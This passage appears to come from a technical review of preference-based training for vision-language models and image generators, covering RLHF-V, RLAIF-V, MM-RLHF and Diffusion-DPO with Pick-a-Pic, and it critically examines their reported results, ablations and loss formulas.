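The researchers also tested whether models infer objects from the type of scene, such as a person from a street. They took the ten most common objects in four kinds of scene and compared how often a model invented them in those scenes and across all images. RLHF-V's rate was 1.7 percentage points higher in the matching scenes, against 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that corrections teach a model where to stop generalising. However, the relative increase was about the same for RLHF-V and LLaVA-1.5. RLHF-V's rate rose from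 about 3.9% across all images to 5.6% in the matching scenes, and LLaVA-1.5's from about 21.8% to 31.0%, an increase of a little over 40% in both cases. The comparison leaves out Muffin, so it can't show what the training changed.

### How much the corrections contributed

RLHF-V's recipe included more than corrections. Before the preference training, the researchers tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of ordinary questions about photographs with short answers by people. They also stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, which teaches the model to describe things it can't see. Their ablations, in which they removed one component at a time, help to separate these causes:

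| MHumanEval, % of responses with a hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Corrections with dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |

Of the net 28 responses that lost all their hallucinations, 14 are due to tuning on ordinary questions, which involved no preference data. The corrections account for another 11, and the dense weighting for 3. Three responses out of 146 is too few to show that the weighting works, particularly as it did not improve the results for objects and seemed to make those for numbers slightly worse. Leaving out random cropping made a bigger difference than the weighting did.

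The corrections look more effective when only object hallucinations are counted. VQAv2 tuning did not change the rate of these, and the whole fall from about 34% to 22% came with the corrections. Most of the fall in number hallucinations came with VQAv2 tuning, presumably because VQAv2 has many counting questions.

Yu and colleagues also compared their corrections with 2,200 rankings from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset. Muffin's hallucination rate was similar whether it was trained on only 200 corrections or on all the rankings. This is the most direct evidence for editing over ranking, but the corrected responses came from Muffin itself, while the ranked ones came from a LLaVA model. A fair test would have had people rank pairs of Muffin's own responses.

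### Learning words the model would not have written

Where the responses come from may matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO learns well only from *on-policy* data, meaning text that the starting model would produce with reasonable probability. An annotator's correction is often not on-policy, since the model might have written the right words in the first place if it had assigned them a high probability.

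Their argument starts from the KL penalty, which grows without limit as a response's original probability approaches zero. They infer that DPO can never teach a model a response it would never have given. Strictly, this applies only to a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't assign. Their second, more practical point is that training on a pair can almost stop while the model still hardly ever writes the preferred response. Suppose training raises the preferred response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, while the rejected response's probability stays the same. That is a millionfold increase, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the quantity inside the DPO loss is about 6.9, and the pair's influence on further training drops to about 0.1% of its maximum. Dense DPO should reduce this problem, because dividing by $N$ keeps the score small.

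Consistent with this argument, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms when Yu and colleagues trained it on their corrections of Muffin's responses. The corrections clearly taught Muffin something, but it may have learned mainly to avoid the wrong words, which is enough to lower the DPO loss. A model that has learned to leave out "blue kettle", but not what to write instead, will tend to write less.

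Yang and colleagues proposed adding a step before DPO, in which GPT-4V makes minimal corrections to the model's responses and the model learns to imitate the corrected versions. The corrections are therefore no longer improbable to the model when DPO begins. With 4,800 examples, this cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER by a further 13% compared with the best earlier method, which used 16,000.

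### Whether the descriptions lost detail

RLHF-V's scores for descriptive detail are mixed. The LLaVA-Bench detail score fell from 79.7 to 75.3, while informativeness on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0. LLaVA-Bench requires full descriptions, while most MMHal-Bench questions need only a few words in response, so a model could write less detailed descriptions and still answer narrow questions better. The rise in informativeness may also partly reflect accuracy, because MMHal-Bench's standard scale combines the two and the researchers don't explain how they separated them.

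Yu and colleagues conclude that RLHF-V became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. The conversation score supports this, but the only score for long descriptions went down. They did not report how many correct details the model gave before and after training, which would have settled the question.

The detail scores are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues give LLaVA-RLHF 74.3 for detail, but Sun and colleagues reported 82.5 for their 13-billion-parameter model. The other two scores are close, at 93.8 against 93.9 for conversation and 111.4 against 110.1 for complex reasoning. GPT-4's grades on so few questions vary between runs, but an 8.2-point gap on only one of three scores is odd. Plain LLaVA also has 74.3 in both papers, so a copying error is possible, though nothing confirms it. RLHF-V's 75.3 is slightly above one figure for LLaVA-RLHF and well below the other, so the two models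 can't be ranked on detail. RLHF-V's own drop of 4.4 points is smaller than the unexplained gap, so it gives reason to suspect lost detail but doesn't prove it.

GPT-4V named about 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V, with a similar rate of object hallucination. Yu and colleagues credit GPT-4V's stronger language model and higher image resolution. They then fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 of GPT-4V's descriptions to try to make its own equally full. It mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but object hallucinations rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, and hallucinations of any type from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's starting rate. This fits Sun and colleagues' suspicion that example answers teach a model to guess at what it can't make out.

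### Measuring accuracy and coverage together

In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) trained models on an enlarged version of the RLHF-V data, with about 5,000 pairs, and kept the extra weight on corrected segments. They added pairs in which the description stays the same and the image changes, which teach the model to give the correct description a higher probability with the clean image than with a noisy copy. Muffin trained this way hallucinated 52.7% less on Object HalBench than with ordinary DPO. However, Lee points out that when Fu and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-1.6, the model mentioned a smaller share of the real objects, although its responses stayed about as long.

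A single score for hallucination can't reveal such a loss. Ye and colleagues therefore split a description into the smallest statements that make sense by themselves and calculate two scores:

$$s_p = \frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}$$

$P$ is the set of statements in the model's description, and $P_{\text{true}}$ is the set of correct ones. $O$ is the set of statements in a very detailed reference description, and $Q$ is the set of the model's statements that match the reference. $P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q$ is the set of correct statements that the reference lacks. Precision, $s_p$, measures accuracy, and recall, $s_r$, measures coverage. Suppose a model makes 10 statements, 8 of them are correct, and 6 of those 8 match a reference containing 12 statements. Precision is 8/10, or 80%, and recall is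 (6 + 2)/(12 + 2), or 57%. The two correct details missing from the reference count in the model's favour, whereas a simple comparison with the reference would ignore them or treat them as inventions.

The final score combines precision and recall, so it drops if either is low. Across 500 descriptions, its correlation with human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next best automatic measure.

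Ye and colleagues then used the same idea for training. They built one reward model for the share of statements that were correct and another for the number of statements, using labels from other AI models rather than people. The combined score for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, out of 100, changed as follows:

| Reward | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Accuracy only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
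| Number of statements only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding accuracy alone, as RLHF-V's corrections do, barely improved the descriptions on this measure, and rewarding quantity alone made them much worse. Rewarding both worked much better than rewarding either alone, although the test is similar enough to the reward to inflate the method's score. *CCCaption* (2026) also trains with separate rewards for completeness and correctness.

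*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Lee, 2026) compared methods for reducing hallucination on three older models and found none that made descriptions both more accurate and more informative. It also scored the four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on a combination of object precision and recall, and none did significantly better than the base model. Three of them left out 36% to 51% of the real objects that the base model mentioned late in its captions, but only 3% to 7% of those it mentioned early. Making these three write longer captions didn't help, because at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects they had already named.

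Lee restored missing objects by appending those that the base model had named with high confidence. Coverage returned almost fully, and hallucination stayed below the base model's level. But more than half of the appended objects were wrong, which erased much of the gain in accuracy.

### Credit for each part of a sentence

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to the idea behind RLHF-V, that feedback should apply to the specific words that prompted it. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a considerably stronger model than Muffin, and scored captions by the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, which is low if either one is low. The untrained model scored 76.5 on AMBER. Ordinary DPO raised this slightly, to 77.7, but Yang and colleagues' method lowered it to 67.8, and GRPO, which scores whole responses, lowered it to 69.9. In a separate test, GRPO cut the average number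 of facts in a detailed description from 41.6 to 31.7.

They explain the loss by the way GRPO assigns credit. If a response contains one invented object, GRPO also penalises every correct statement in it, so the safest policy is to make fewer statements. Their alternative scores each part of a sentence separately. A part with an invented object gets a penalty, one that names a real object gets a reward, and one that names no object gets a small penalty. If an image shows a lemon but no kettle, only the first part of "one lemon lies on the worktop, a blue kettle stands beside it, and the room feels cosy" would earn a reward. The caption score rose to 82.8, almost entirely because coverage increased from 64.0% to 73.2%. The hallucination rate fell only from 4.9% to 4.8%.

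The rewards came from a list of 160 kinds of object. An AI model checked the list against 5,000 images, and people verified a sample of the results. The method therefore gives no direct feedback on positions, numbers or colours, which accounted for nearly half of the errors that RLHF-V's annotators corrected. People editing text can correct all of these at once, but editing is slow, and none of these later projects collected many new human corrections.

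Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, also assign credit by position. They split captions from six models into quarters and compared each sentence with a detailed human description. False statements were most common in the middle, where models try to add finer detail. The last quarter had more sentences that matched nothing in the reference, such as remarks about a pleasant atmosphere, although some may be true details that the reference omits. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for correct fine details in the middle and a penalty for vague sentences at the end. The share of closing sentences that the reference supported rose from 29% to 44%, and the share that it contradicted fell from 30% to 24%.

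The captions also grew from 257 to 412 tokens on one test set, but facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.46 to 3.43, so there were about 14 facts per caption both before and after training. On the other test set, facts per caption rose from about 12 to 14, while the captions became nearly twice as long.

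## MM-RLHF: scoring and ranking image answers at larger scale

RLHF-V's annotators corrected about 1,400 descriptions, addressing only false statements. *MM-RLHF*, a 2025 project by researchers at the video company Kuaishou, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions, collected more than 120,000 preference pairs on a much wider range of tasks. Earlier projects had concentrated on hallucination and conversation, but these researchers wanted to find out whether human preferences could also make a vision-language model better at maths, chart reading and refusing harmful requests.

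### Choosing the questions and answers

MM-RLHF started with over 10 million questions about images from existing datasets. Only 12% of them needed a long answer, so a random sample would have contained few requests for descriptions. The researchers therefore sampled long-answer, short-answer and multiple-choice questions in a ratio of 4:5:1. They counted an answer as long if GPT-4o used more than 128 characters, only about 20 words. To keep the sample varied, they sorted the images into 100 groups by visual similarity and drew questions at random from each group. With video and safety questions, the total came to 29,997, of which 9,575 had long answers.

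Four models answered the image and safety questions: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. None of the answers came from the much smaller models that the researchers later trained.

### Scores, reasons and rankings

More than 50 annotators worked on the answers for two months, and eight experts checked the results. Annotators gave each answer three ratings on five-step scales, with a short reason:

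- faithfulness to the image, including objects, their attributes and how they relate to each other
- helpfulness
- ethics, which covered safety, privacy and fairness

The top faithfulness rating required "useful additional details" as well as precision, so the scale rewarded descriptive detail and not only the absence of errors. Annotators then ranked all the answers to a question and explained the ranking.

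If all the answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one, which avoided preferring one wrong answer to another. If all were equally good, the annotator deliberately added errors to one to create a rejected answer.

The researchers did not publish a cost. They say a question with long answers took over eight minutes on average in one place and six in another. At those rates, these questions alone took roughly 1,000 to 1,300 hours.

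### A reward model that writes a critique

An ordinary reward model learns only which answer won, so it would not have used the annotators' reasons. The MM-RLHF reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. For the kitchen photograph, the critique might point out that the answer mentions a kettle but the burner is empty. The scoring layer takes the question, the answer and this critique as input.

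The model learns to write critiques and score answers at the same time. It learns to write critiques by imitating the annotators' reasons, which GPT-4o had expanded because the originals were too brief to teach much. It learns to score from the annotators' rankings, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The scoring layer takes the expanded human critiques as input during training and the model's own critiques in use.

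The researchers tested several versions on 170 pairs from about 50 questions:

| What the reward model learned from | Pairs ordered correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | 75% | 50% |
| Rankings and the annotators' short reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Rankings and expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
| The same, with human critiques supplied during the test | 93% | 87% |

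The rise from 50% to 67% in the last column amounts to a difference of only about eight questions. With expanded reasons, accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on long answers but fell from 79% to 71% on short ones, perhaps because a short answer leaves little to criticise. The last row suggests that the main weakness was the critiques rather than the scoring.

### Giving clearer preferences more weight

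The researchers trained on every pair of answers with different ranks. An answer ranked first usually beats one ranked fourth clearly, whereas the third and fourth may be almost equally good. Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ for both pairs. The MM-RLHF version, MM-DPO, raises it when the reward model sees a clear difference:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\Big[1 + w\big(1 - e^{-k\delta}\big)\Big]$$

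Here $\delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $\beta_0$ is the default of 0.1. The setting $w = 0.5$ limits the increase in $\beta$ to 50%, and $k = 0.5$ controls how fast $\beta$ approaches that limit. A $\delta$ of 0.5 gives a $\beta$ of 0.111, and a $\delta$ of 4 gives 0.143. At the start of training, a pair's influence on the model is proportional to $\beta$, so the second pair has about 29% more influence than the first. Later the effect reverses, because a larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner once the model has learned the pair. The researchers never let $\beta$ fall below 0.1, so a pair keeps its normal weight even if the reward model scores the rejected answer higher.

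They had first tried to judge clarity from the trained model's own probabilities, as others had done for text models. This didn't help, so they used a separate reward model.

### What changed in LLaVA-OneVision-7B

The researchers tested their models on 27 benchmarks in ten areas. The table gives at least one result for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision in each area:

| Area and measure | Before | After |
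|---|---|---|
| Conversation: LLaVA-in-the-Wild, detail | 91.8 | 104.0 |
| Conversation: WildVision, win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Safety: average unsafe rate (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Hallucination: MMHal-Bench score, 0 to 6 | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Hallucination: MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Reading text in images: OCRBench | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Maths: MathVerse | 16.4% | 18.5% |
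| Several images: MMMU-Pro (vision) | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| Charts and documents: ChartQA | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| General knowledge: MMStar | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| Video: Video-MME, without captions | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| High-resolution scenes: MME-RealWorld (English) | 48.4% | 47.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a 19.5% increase in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety, but gives no formula for either. The conversational figure is presumably an average of relative gains in scores assigned by GPT-4o. All seven of those scores rose, but their average relative gain is 29%, not 19.5%. Without WildVision's win rate, which more than doubled from a low base, the average is 10%.

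The safety figure most closely matches the 65% relative fall in the unsafe rate. This rate averages six tests of how often harmful requests or manipulated images succeed. Two-thirds of the fall came from two tests taken from VLGuard, a dataset that also supplied training prompts, so the gain on unfamiliar attacks may be smaller. A separate average for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests rose from 75.8% to 85.4%. None of the safety tests checked whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

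Scores for most other abilities changed by less than three percentage points. All three high-resolution and real-world scores fell slightly, and the researchers suspect this is because their data had too few very large images.

The results for descriptive detail resemble those for LLaVA-RLHF. GPT-4o rated the detailed descriptions much higher, and the MMHal-Bench score rose, but the share of answers with a hallucination did not change. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%. Part of the conversational gain may come from imitating GPT-4o, which wrote some of the answers the model learned to prefer and then graded the results.

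### Whether people have to do the labelling

*MM-RLHF* defends human annotation with cases that GPT-4o ranked badly. In one, a geometry question left out information needed to find a length. GPT-4o gave the top rank to an answer that calculated the length anyway, while the human annotator pointed out that the question had no solution.

The researchers also had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight answers per question and used reward models to rank them. Training on these rankings helped far less than training on human rankings. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong, so there was no correct answer to prefer. However, the human-ranked answers also came from larger models, so this comparison can't isolate how much of the advantage came from the human labels.

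### RLAIF-V: checking an answer claim by claim

Several of the RLHF-V researchers had already replaced their annotators with open models. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question from the model they wanted to train. A language model then split each answer into separate factual claims and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A vision-language model, the labeller, took the image and each question as input and assigned probabilities to yes and no. An answer lost one point for every claim that the labeller rated more likely false than true.

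If an answer mentions a blue kettle and two lemons, and the labeller rejects both claims, it scores −2. An answer that mentions only the one lemon in the image scores 0 and is preferred. Correct claims add no points, so an answer can also be preferred because it makes fewer claims. The researchers partly guarded against this by keeping the average length difference between preferred and rejected answers below one word.

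People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs produced by splitting the answers, compared with 66.7% when the same labeller gave each whole answer a single score. Agreement meant thinking the preferred answer was at least as good as the other, so ties raise both figures.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO in four rounds, using new answers to 4,000 questions each time. On Object HalBench, the share of its descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. On MHumanEval, its rate for hallucinations of any type fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, lower than the 53.4% of its labeller, a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, served as its own labeller, and its rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

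Yu, Zhang and colleagues also compared their pairs with the human corrections from RLHF-V, using the same questions to train LLaVA-1.5:

| Training pairs | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Human corrections from RLHF-V | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own answers, labelled by an open model | 10.1% |
| The same, with human-corrected text as the preferred answer | 25.7% |

The human-corrected text was more accurate but made training less effective, probably because it was corrected from other models' descriptions and so was not on-policy for LLaVA-1.5. However, adding RLHF-V's corrections to the AI-labelled pairs reduced hallucination further.

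### Pairs from the model's own answers

In a later experiment, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a first round of training and then continued in two ways, with the same questions and rejected answers. The preferred answers were either the model's own or reference answers from existing datasets. The model included an invented object in 13.7% of its descriptions after training on its own answers and in 24.3% after training on the reference answers, although the reference answers should have been at least as accurate.

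They explain this with a proof about single words. If the model's most probable next word is a hallucination, training on a reference answer does not help correct words that aren't in that answer become more probable than the hallucination. But the proof doesn't cover the correct word that is in the reference answer, so it doesn't show that such training must fail.

A classifier labelled each answer as containing a hallucination or not. Like LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, it was given extra text to help it, here the correct answer to the question. It learned from 8,400 answers labelled by the AI model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers kept a question only if its answers included at least one with a hallucination and one without. Without this filter, the preferred answer could itself contain a hallucination, and the hallucination rate rose from 13.7% to 19.0%.

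They also weighted the pairs, but in the opposite direction from MM-RLHF. A pair had a weight of 1 if the model couldn't yet tell its two answers apart, and the weight fell towards 0.5 as the difference became clear in either direction. This lowered the rate from 13.7% to 12.3%. The two results don't contradict each other, because MM-RLHF used a reward model to find pairs with a reliable label, while this method gives more weight to pairs the model can still learn from.

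The improvement came with some loss of descriptive detail. On AMBER, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 13.6%, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 51.6% to 48.6%.

Two answers from the same model can be so similar that it learns little from comparing them. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) gives the model a hint when it writes the better answer, so the two answers differ more but are still the model's own text.

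### Pairs made with altered images

Altering the image is another way to produce a worse answer without an annotator. *DA-DPO* (2026) trains on 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers either came from weakened images or contain errors that a language model inserted. In *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), the model writes the preferred answer with an enhanced close-up of the relevant part of the image, and the rejected answer from a degraded image.

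Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, use generated images instead. The model describes a photograph several times, and a text-to-image model makes a picture from each description. An automatic judge lists what each picture has in common with the photograph and combines the lists into a cue. If a description invents a kettle, the kettle may appear in the picture but not in the photograph, so it should stay off the list. The model then describes the photograph eight more times using the cue, and the judge picks the best and worst descriptions as a pair. During DPO the model sees only the photograph, so it has to learn to do without the cue.

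LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on five hallucination measures fell from 25.2 to 3.7. Most of this drop didn't depend on the drawings, since the same procedure without them reached 7.1. Who wrote the answers mattered more. When GPT-5 mini, a much stronger model, wrote them, the average was 15.6 even with the drawings.

Gains on newer models were far smaller. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 9.5 to 8.2, and InternVL3.5-8B from 8.7 to 6.8. Large reductions on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that most of these studies still use, therefore poorly predict what the same training would do for a current model.

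Nam and Jeong also retested the released RLAIF-V model on CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about counts, positions and depth. It scored 42.4%, compared with 61.9% for the original LLaVA-1.5 and 64.4% for Nam and Jeong's own model. Some of the drop from LLaVA-1.5 may come from trouble with the multiple-choice format, but the result shows that a model can hallucinate less in its descriptions and still do worse on other questions about images.

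Labels from AI models have reduced hallucination at least as well as human labels, mainly because they are cheap enough to collect again each time the model changes. None of these studies had people label the same fresh answers, but the 96.7% agreement in RLAIF-V suggests that human labels would have differed little. The evidence doesn't extend to helpfulness or tone, which can't be broken down into claims to check against the image.

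### Human preferences beside checkable rewards

In the final stage of training, recent vision-language models learn from rewards that a program can check as well as from preferences of any kind. These rewards follow fixed rules, such as comparing a count with the right answer, which *SSL-R1* (2026) describes as simpler than relying on a reward model. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) calls them the key technique for improving reasoning about images. Its main criticism is that they give every part of a response the same credit, which Long and colleagues also criticized in GRPO.

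The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in two parts. The first uses about 30,000 questions in areas such as maths, coding and locating objects, where rules or running code can verify the answer. The second covers general tasks, including image captions, and rewards the model for following instructions and matching human preferences. The preference reward applies to open-ended or subjective requests and covers helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style. The second part also includes some checkable tasks, such as reading difficult clocks and counting objects that appear in unexpected numbers, to correct false assumptions from earlier training.

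The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of this smaller open model trained it for 600 rounds on checkable rewards, then 300 rounds that they call RLHF, then 500 more on checkable rewards. When the model locates an object, the checkable reward depends on how closely its box or point matches the true position, so the model gets direct feedback on one kind of descriptive detail. For the RLHF rounds, the developers chose requests with no checkable answer, many of them from public arenas where people compare models.

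A reward model, rather than a person, judged the answers during those 300 rounds. It compared each answer with one from a stronger model and wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, much as the MM-RLHF reward model writes a critique first. The developers added penalties for overconfident claims and for mixing languages, and they gave no reward to an answer with an invented reference or link.

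## Diffusion-DPO: choosing the better of two generated images

An image generated from a prompt has no original to check it against, as a description of a photograph does, and a short prompt leaves most of the image unspecified. Developers therefore usually ask people which of two images they prefer. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an image generator directly on such choices. The choices used in the paper came from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset made by people generating images from their own prompts.

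### Choices from a web application

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that anyone could use to generate images. The user writes a prompt, receives two images, and either picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. The researchers also tried showing four images, and showing two without the option of a tie, but two images with ties kept users more engaged and gave better agreement between raters.

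The users were unpaid and came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They signed in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the researchers banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the application at once. The first experiments used a version with 583,747 training examples, from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. Later work mostly uses the second version, which has 851,293 pairs, excluding ties.

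Users who judge their own prompts know what they wanted. An outside rater who reads "Female portrait photo", one of the prompts in the dataset, learns almost nothing about the picture its writer had in mind. But the data is less varied than the number of examples suggests. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of the examples come from the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times. Consecutive comparisons also share an image, because the chosen one stays on the screen.

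### PickScore

Kirstain and colleagues used the choices to train PickScore, a reward model built on CLIP. CLIP converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which are more alike the better the text fits the image. PickScore keeps this design:

$$s(x,y) = T\; E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the image, the two $E$s are CLIP's text and image encoders, and $T$ is a learned scaling factor. Training adjusts the encoders so that the difference between two images' scores predicts the user's choice under the Bradley–Terry formula. For a tie, the target is 50%. Examples from a frequent prompt get proportionally less weight, which limits the harm from repeated prompts.

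On 500 unseen examples, PickScore predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy, against 60.8% for the original CLIP and 68.0% for human experts. Random guessing would score 56.8%, because a tie can earn half a point. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman performance, but the experts were the researchers' own friends and colleagues, they had to guess what a stranger wanted, and PickScore beat them by only about 13 of the 500 examples. The low human score is more informative, because it shows that people are not very good at predicting which picture someone else will prefer.

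PickScore was more useful for selecting images. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and kept the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Raters preferred it to an ordinary single image 71.4% of the time. Many of the generated images came from prompts with added phrases such as "award-winning" and "highly detailed", but these phrases don't explain the gain, since raters preferred PickScore's choice to a random image made with them even more often, 82.0% of the time. PickScore often chose a more attractive image than CLIP did, though sometimes one that matched the prompt less well. Its training does not single out artifacts.

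### Who rated what in other datasets

Other datasets from the same period relied on different people. The first Human Preference Score, from *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), is based on 25,205 choices by 2,659 Discord users, who had usually generated four images and picked one to refine. Annotators for *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), recruited through a data-labelling company, rated images from other people's prompts for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them, which produced 136,892 pairs. The second Human Preference Score dataset has 798,090 choices by contractors without training in art, who compared the outputs of several models and some real photographs. The third, from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), has 1.17 million comparisons. Some are Midjourney users' own choices, and 9 to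 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs.

### From the probability of an image to denoising error

The DPO loss needs the probability of each output, and a diffusion model provides no such number for a picture. Generation runs from pure noise, $x_T$, through intermediate stages to the finished image, $x_0$. Countless paths could end at the same image, and its probability is the total over all of them:

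$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $x_{0:T}$ is a whole path from noise to image. Summing over every path is infeasible, as *PopAlign* (2024) notes. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions that the probability can also be calculated by solving a differential equation, but this takes a lot of computation. Training through the whole generation process can also make the gradients vanish or explode.

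Diffusion-DPO avoids the sum by assigning the reward to a path instead of a finished image. The algebra of DPO works as before, and the troublesome $Z$ cancels again. The probability of one known path is easy to calculate, because it is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Both models start from the same kind of noise, so the starting point drops out:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

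Pick-a-Pic stores only finished images, so the path of noisy images that led to each one is still missing. Diffusion-DPO substitutes noisy images made by adding fresh noise $\epsilon$ to the finished image $x_0$, as in ordinary diffusion training. Each noisy image is $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the image and of the noise goes into the mixture. This is an approximation, because the generator probably didn't pass through those particular noisy images when it made the picture.

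The sum can have hundreds of terms, so training picks one step at random and multiplies its term by $T$. Jensen's inequality justifies this: because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average single-step loss is an upper bound on the loss for the full sum, and reducing the average lowers that bound.

The last move brings in the denoising error. Each step of a diffusion model has a Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability falls with the squared distance from its centre. In terms of noise, this distance is the model's usual training error, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise it predicts:

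$$e_\theta = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

With $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the same error in the frozen reference model, the log-ratio for a step is proportional to $e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta$. In other words, an image counts as likelier than before if the trained model removes noise from it more accurately than the reference model does. Putting this into the DPO loss gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(-B\big[(e_\theta^{w} - e_{\text{ref}}^{w}) - (e_\theta^{l} - e_{\text{ref}}^{l})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

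where $w$ marks the preferred image and $l$ the rejected one. $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the preferred image, and also when it gets worse at denoising the rejected one.

### A worked example with invented errors

Suppose a user preferred one harbour picture to another. The numbers below are invented. They are average squared errors at one noise level, with $B = 2{,}500$:

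| Invented denoising errors | Reference model | Trained model, case A | Trained model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred picture | 0.1200 | 0.1196 | 0.1210 |
| Rejected picture | 0.1300 | 0.1304 | 0.1318 |
| Value in square brackets | 0 | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In case A, the error on the preferred picture fell by 0.0004 and the error on the rejected one rose by 0.0004. The value in square brackets is therefore −0.0008, and multiplying by −2,500 gives 2. Since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, the loss is about 0.13. Such small changes in error affect the loss this much only because $B$ is so large.

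In case B, the trained model has become worse at denoising both images, but the loss is the same because denoising worsened more for the rejected image. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) describes the loss as improving denoising of preferred images more than of rejected ones. That is the intended result, but the formula depends only on the difference between the two changes. Ordinary DPO has the same weakness.

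The formula also makes it hard for the model to learn from small flaws. The error is computed over the whole picture, so a hand that fills 1% of a portrait contributes about 1% of the terms, even if the hand was the only reason the user chose that portrait. Fine texture is visible only at low noise levels, so few training steps provide much information about it. If a user rejected a picture because of a sixth finger, the model would therefore learn mostly about other differences between the two pictures.

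### Stable Diffusion XL before and after training

Wallace and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open text-to-image model released in 2023. Their evaluation compared images on general preference, visual appeal and fit to the prompt. *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) adopted the same three-question format, with GPT-4o as the judge, and worded the questions as follows:

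- "Which image do you prefer given the prompt?"
- "Which image is more visually appealing?"
- "Which image better fits the text description?"

None of these three questions is about generated detail. A rater who notices a malformed hand may well find the picture less appealing because of it, but the answer doesn't record that. A win on any of the questions could therefore come with better hands, worse hands or no change.

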